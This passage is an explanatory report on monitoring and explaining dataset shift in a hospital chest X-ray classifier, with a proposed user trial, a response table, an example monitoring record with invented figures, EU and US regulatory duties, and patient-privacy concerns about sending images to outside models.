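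The study offers better evidence that descriptions can help with retraining. Yan and colleagues trained a person detector for one more round, with extra weight on images like those in eight problem slices. They found these images by comparing embeddings or by searching with the written description. The detector's overall score rose from 0.754 to 0.788 with the first method and 0.785 with the second, while an extra round on the original data lowered it to 0.727. The written descriptions were therefore about as useful as the slices' own images for finding relevant training images. The gains may be smaller on new data, because the researchers measured them on the same images they had used to find the slices.

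### A trial of harm judgements

Neither study asked people to judge whether a shift was harmful. A trial could do this with old hospital data, for which later diagnoses show how much a classifier's error really changed. Radiologists and monitoring staff would look at a series of past shifts. For each one, they would decide whether the error had risen by more than a stated tolerance, and what they would do about it. The trial would randomly assign each case to one of four displays:

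- The alarm alone.
- The alarm and example images from both periods.
- The alarm, the images and a true description.
- The alarm, the images and a false description that sounds equally plausible.

The false descriptions are necessary because real systems produce them. Suppose that, compared with images alone, a true description raises the share of correct judgements by 10 percentage points and a false one lowers it by 20. If a share f of descriptions is false, the average effect is

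10(1 − f) − 20f,

which is positive only if f is below one third.

The cases should include harmless shifts with worrying descriptions, such as "shows a collapsed lung", and harmful shifts with dull ones, such as "slightly off-centre". Otherwise participants could do well by judging only how alarming a description sounds. The trial should also record participants' confidence and how long they take, since a description that saves an hour could be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

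The trial would need about 360 judgements per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct. Thirty people could provide these by each judging 12 cases with each display. The trial would need more judgements if those by the same person, or about the same case, tend to agree.

### Choosing a response

A description alone is enough to start an investigation, but every other response requires more information.

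| Response | When it makes sense | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The error can't have risen by more than the tolerance | A confidence interval for the change in error |
| Investigate | The cause is unclear | Machine settings, software updates and admission records from the period |
| Label a sample | The shift could be harmful, but nobody has measured its effect | Which images fit the description, and how many labels a useful estimate takes |
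| Restrict use | The classifier does badly on a group that staff can recognise | The error on that group, and how well radiologists do without the classifier |
| Recalibrate | Only the prevalence of the disease has changed | The new prevalence, and evidence that the images have not changed in other ways |
| Retrain | The classifier is not accurate enough on a group that will keep coming | Enough labelled images of the group for both training and testing |
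| Report | Patients may have come to harm, or the manufacturer has to fix the fault | When the problem began, which patients it affected and how large the error was |

Descriptions are particularly useful for restricting a classifier's use, because staff need an instruction they can follow, such as "don't use it on bedside X-rays" rather than "don't use it on cluster 17." The hospital can quickly lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, so it can reasonably impose one on weaker evidence than it would want for retraining.

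Naveed and colleagues point out that monitoring also depends on clear responsibilities and on the organisation's ability to act. Even a correct description achieves little if nobody at the hospital has the authority to switch off the classifier.

### A complete record

The record below, with invented figures, shows what the hospital might write down about the increase in bedside X-rays.

| Field | Entry |
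|---|---|
| Description | "Bedside chest X-ray taken with a portable machine" |
| Images | 750 reference images and 750 from June, none of which the search had used |
| Prevalence in the reference data | 10% (95% interval: 6% to 14%) |
| Prevalence in June | 40% (35% to 45%) |
| Prevalence difference | 30 percentage points (24 to 36) |
| Example images | Ten that match and ten that don't from each period, picked at random, plus all 16 on which the verifier and the human labeller disagreed |
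| Verifier errors, reference data | Missed 1 of 20 bedside images and wrongly accepted 5 of 180 others |
| Verifier errors, June | Missed 4 of 80 bedside images and wrongly accepted 6 of 120 others |
| Expected rise in error at the old error rates | 4.5 points (2.3 to 6.7) |
| Measured error in June | 20 of 100 bedside images and 5 of 100 standing images |
| Measured rise in overall error | From 6.5% to 11%, or 4.5 points (0.2 to 8.8) |
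| Tolerance, set in advance | 2 points |
| Likely cause | New patients from the geriatric clinic, according to admission records |
| Action | Switch the classifier off for bedside images, inform the manufacturer, label 100 more bedside images and review the decision in a month |

The prevalence figures combine the verifier's answers with 200 human labels from each period, which corrects for the verifier's errors. The intervals are valid only if the hospital counts each patient once.

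The June labels alone can't show whether the rise exceeds the two-point tolerance, because their interval starts at 0.2. The estimate based on old error rates is more precise because the hospital already has diagnoses for all its reference images, including about 150 bedside images. Its whole interval lies above two points. The description makes those old diagnoses usable by identifying which images to compare. If the image files reliably record the type of machine, that field would also identify them, and the hospital should check it first.

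The more precise estimate assumes that the classifier is still as accurate on bedside images as it used to be. Twenty errors in 100 June images are consistent with the old rate of 20%, but also with any rate from about 13% to 29%. The extra labels will narrow that range.

The example images are chosen at random because the highest-scoring matches may be unusually clear cases. Including the disagreements lets a radiologist see which kinds of image the verifier is unreliable on.

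Switching the classifier off for bedside images removes its mistakes, but also its correct answers on the other 80%. Whether patients benefit depends on how accurate the radiologists are without it, which the hospital should measure before the review.

### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, in this case the classifier's manufacturer, to monitor it after sale. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the current text, under which the provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to check whether the system still complies with the Act. Hospitals may supply some of the data, but the manufacturer must run the monitoring system.

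Most medical AI counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because the EU's medical device rules require an outside body to assess it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). Manufacturers have to follow both sets of rules, but they can include the AI Act's monitoring in an existing plan for the device.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for such products to 2 August 2028. Article 72 isn't in the postponed sections, but it depends on them because they define which systems are high-risk and set the requirements that monitoring has to check. The monitoring duty for a chest X-ray classifier should therefore take effect in practice on the same date.

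The regulation also withdrew the European Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

A classifier that is on the market before August 2028 generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The hospital's classifier might therefore be exempt until the manufacturer retrains it in response to a shift, if retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

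Article 72 doesn't mention drift or require an explanation of it. A manufacturer could apparently meet the duty with regular performance figures, without describing how the patients or machines had changed. But Taylor Wessing lists accuracy and robustness among the requirements for high-risk systems, and a manufacturer that finds a drop in accuracy will usually need to know the cause to correct it. The hospital's record could help identify that cause, and the Commission's template may yet require something similar.

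The rules may change again before 2028. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of medical AI in real use. The topics in Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* include performance metrics, data sources and review by human experts. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the FDA asked about ways to detect and respond to changes in performance, but did not intend the request to communicate new expectations. The request therefore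 doesn't oblige anyone to explain drift.

In draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA advises manufacturers to have a monitoring plan "to help identify and respond to changes in performance". Responding to a change often requires explaining it, but the FDA doesn't ask for an explanation in the quoted passage.

### Patient images and outside models

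Some description systems send images to commercial models. RadDiff, for example, sends sample X-rays to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. Its developers tested it on a public research collection, but a hospital that copied the design would send out its own patients' images. Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that using an outside model can conflict with patients' consent or with rules on where data may be kept. Logs may also store sensitive prompts longer than the rules allow.

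The AI Act doesn't relax these rules, because EU data protection law still applies alongside it. The EU did add an exception in 2026 that lets hospitals and manufacturers process sensitive data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias. This could cover checking whether a shift had made the classifier less accurate for one ethnic group. But the exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and it forbids giving other parties the sensitive data or access to it. A hospital would therefore need another legal basis to send X-rays to an outside model.

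The number of images that leave the hospital depends on which steps use an outside model. A proposer given 20 images from each side in each of three rounds receives at most 120, while a verifier may need all 3,000. The hospital could run the verifier on its own computers with an open-weight model such as Qwen3-VL.

An operator could also caption the images locally and send only the captions to an outside language model. Captions can still identify someone, for example by combining an exact age with a rare condition. Running the language model locally too would avoid this risk and might reduce accuracy only slightly, since VisDiff did almost as well with a weaker language model.

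X-rays can have names or dates printed on the image itself, so deleting the patient's name from the image file isn't always enough. Cropping the edges removes much of this text, but also the dark borders that would reveal the new machines, so it is better to cover only the text.

The monitoring record needs similar care. It can refer to example images by internal codes instead of containing copies, so that only authorised staff can open them. A description can identify a patient even without an image. If "heart on the right side" matches only one patient in June, colleagues may know who it is. A version for the manufacturer could therefore leave out descriptions that fit only a few people.
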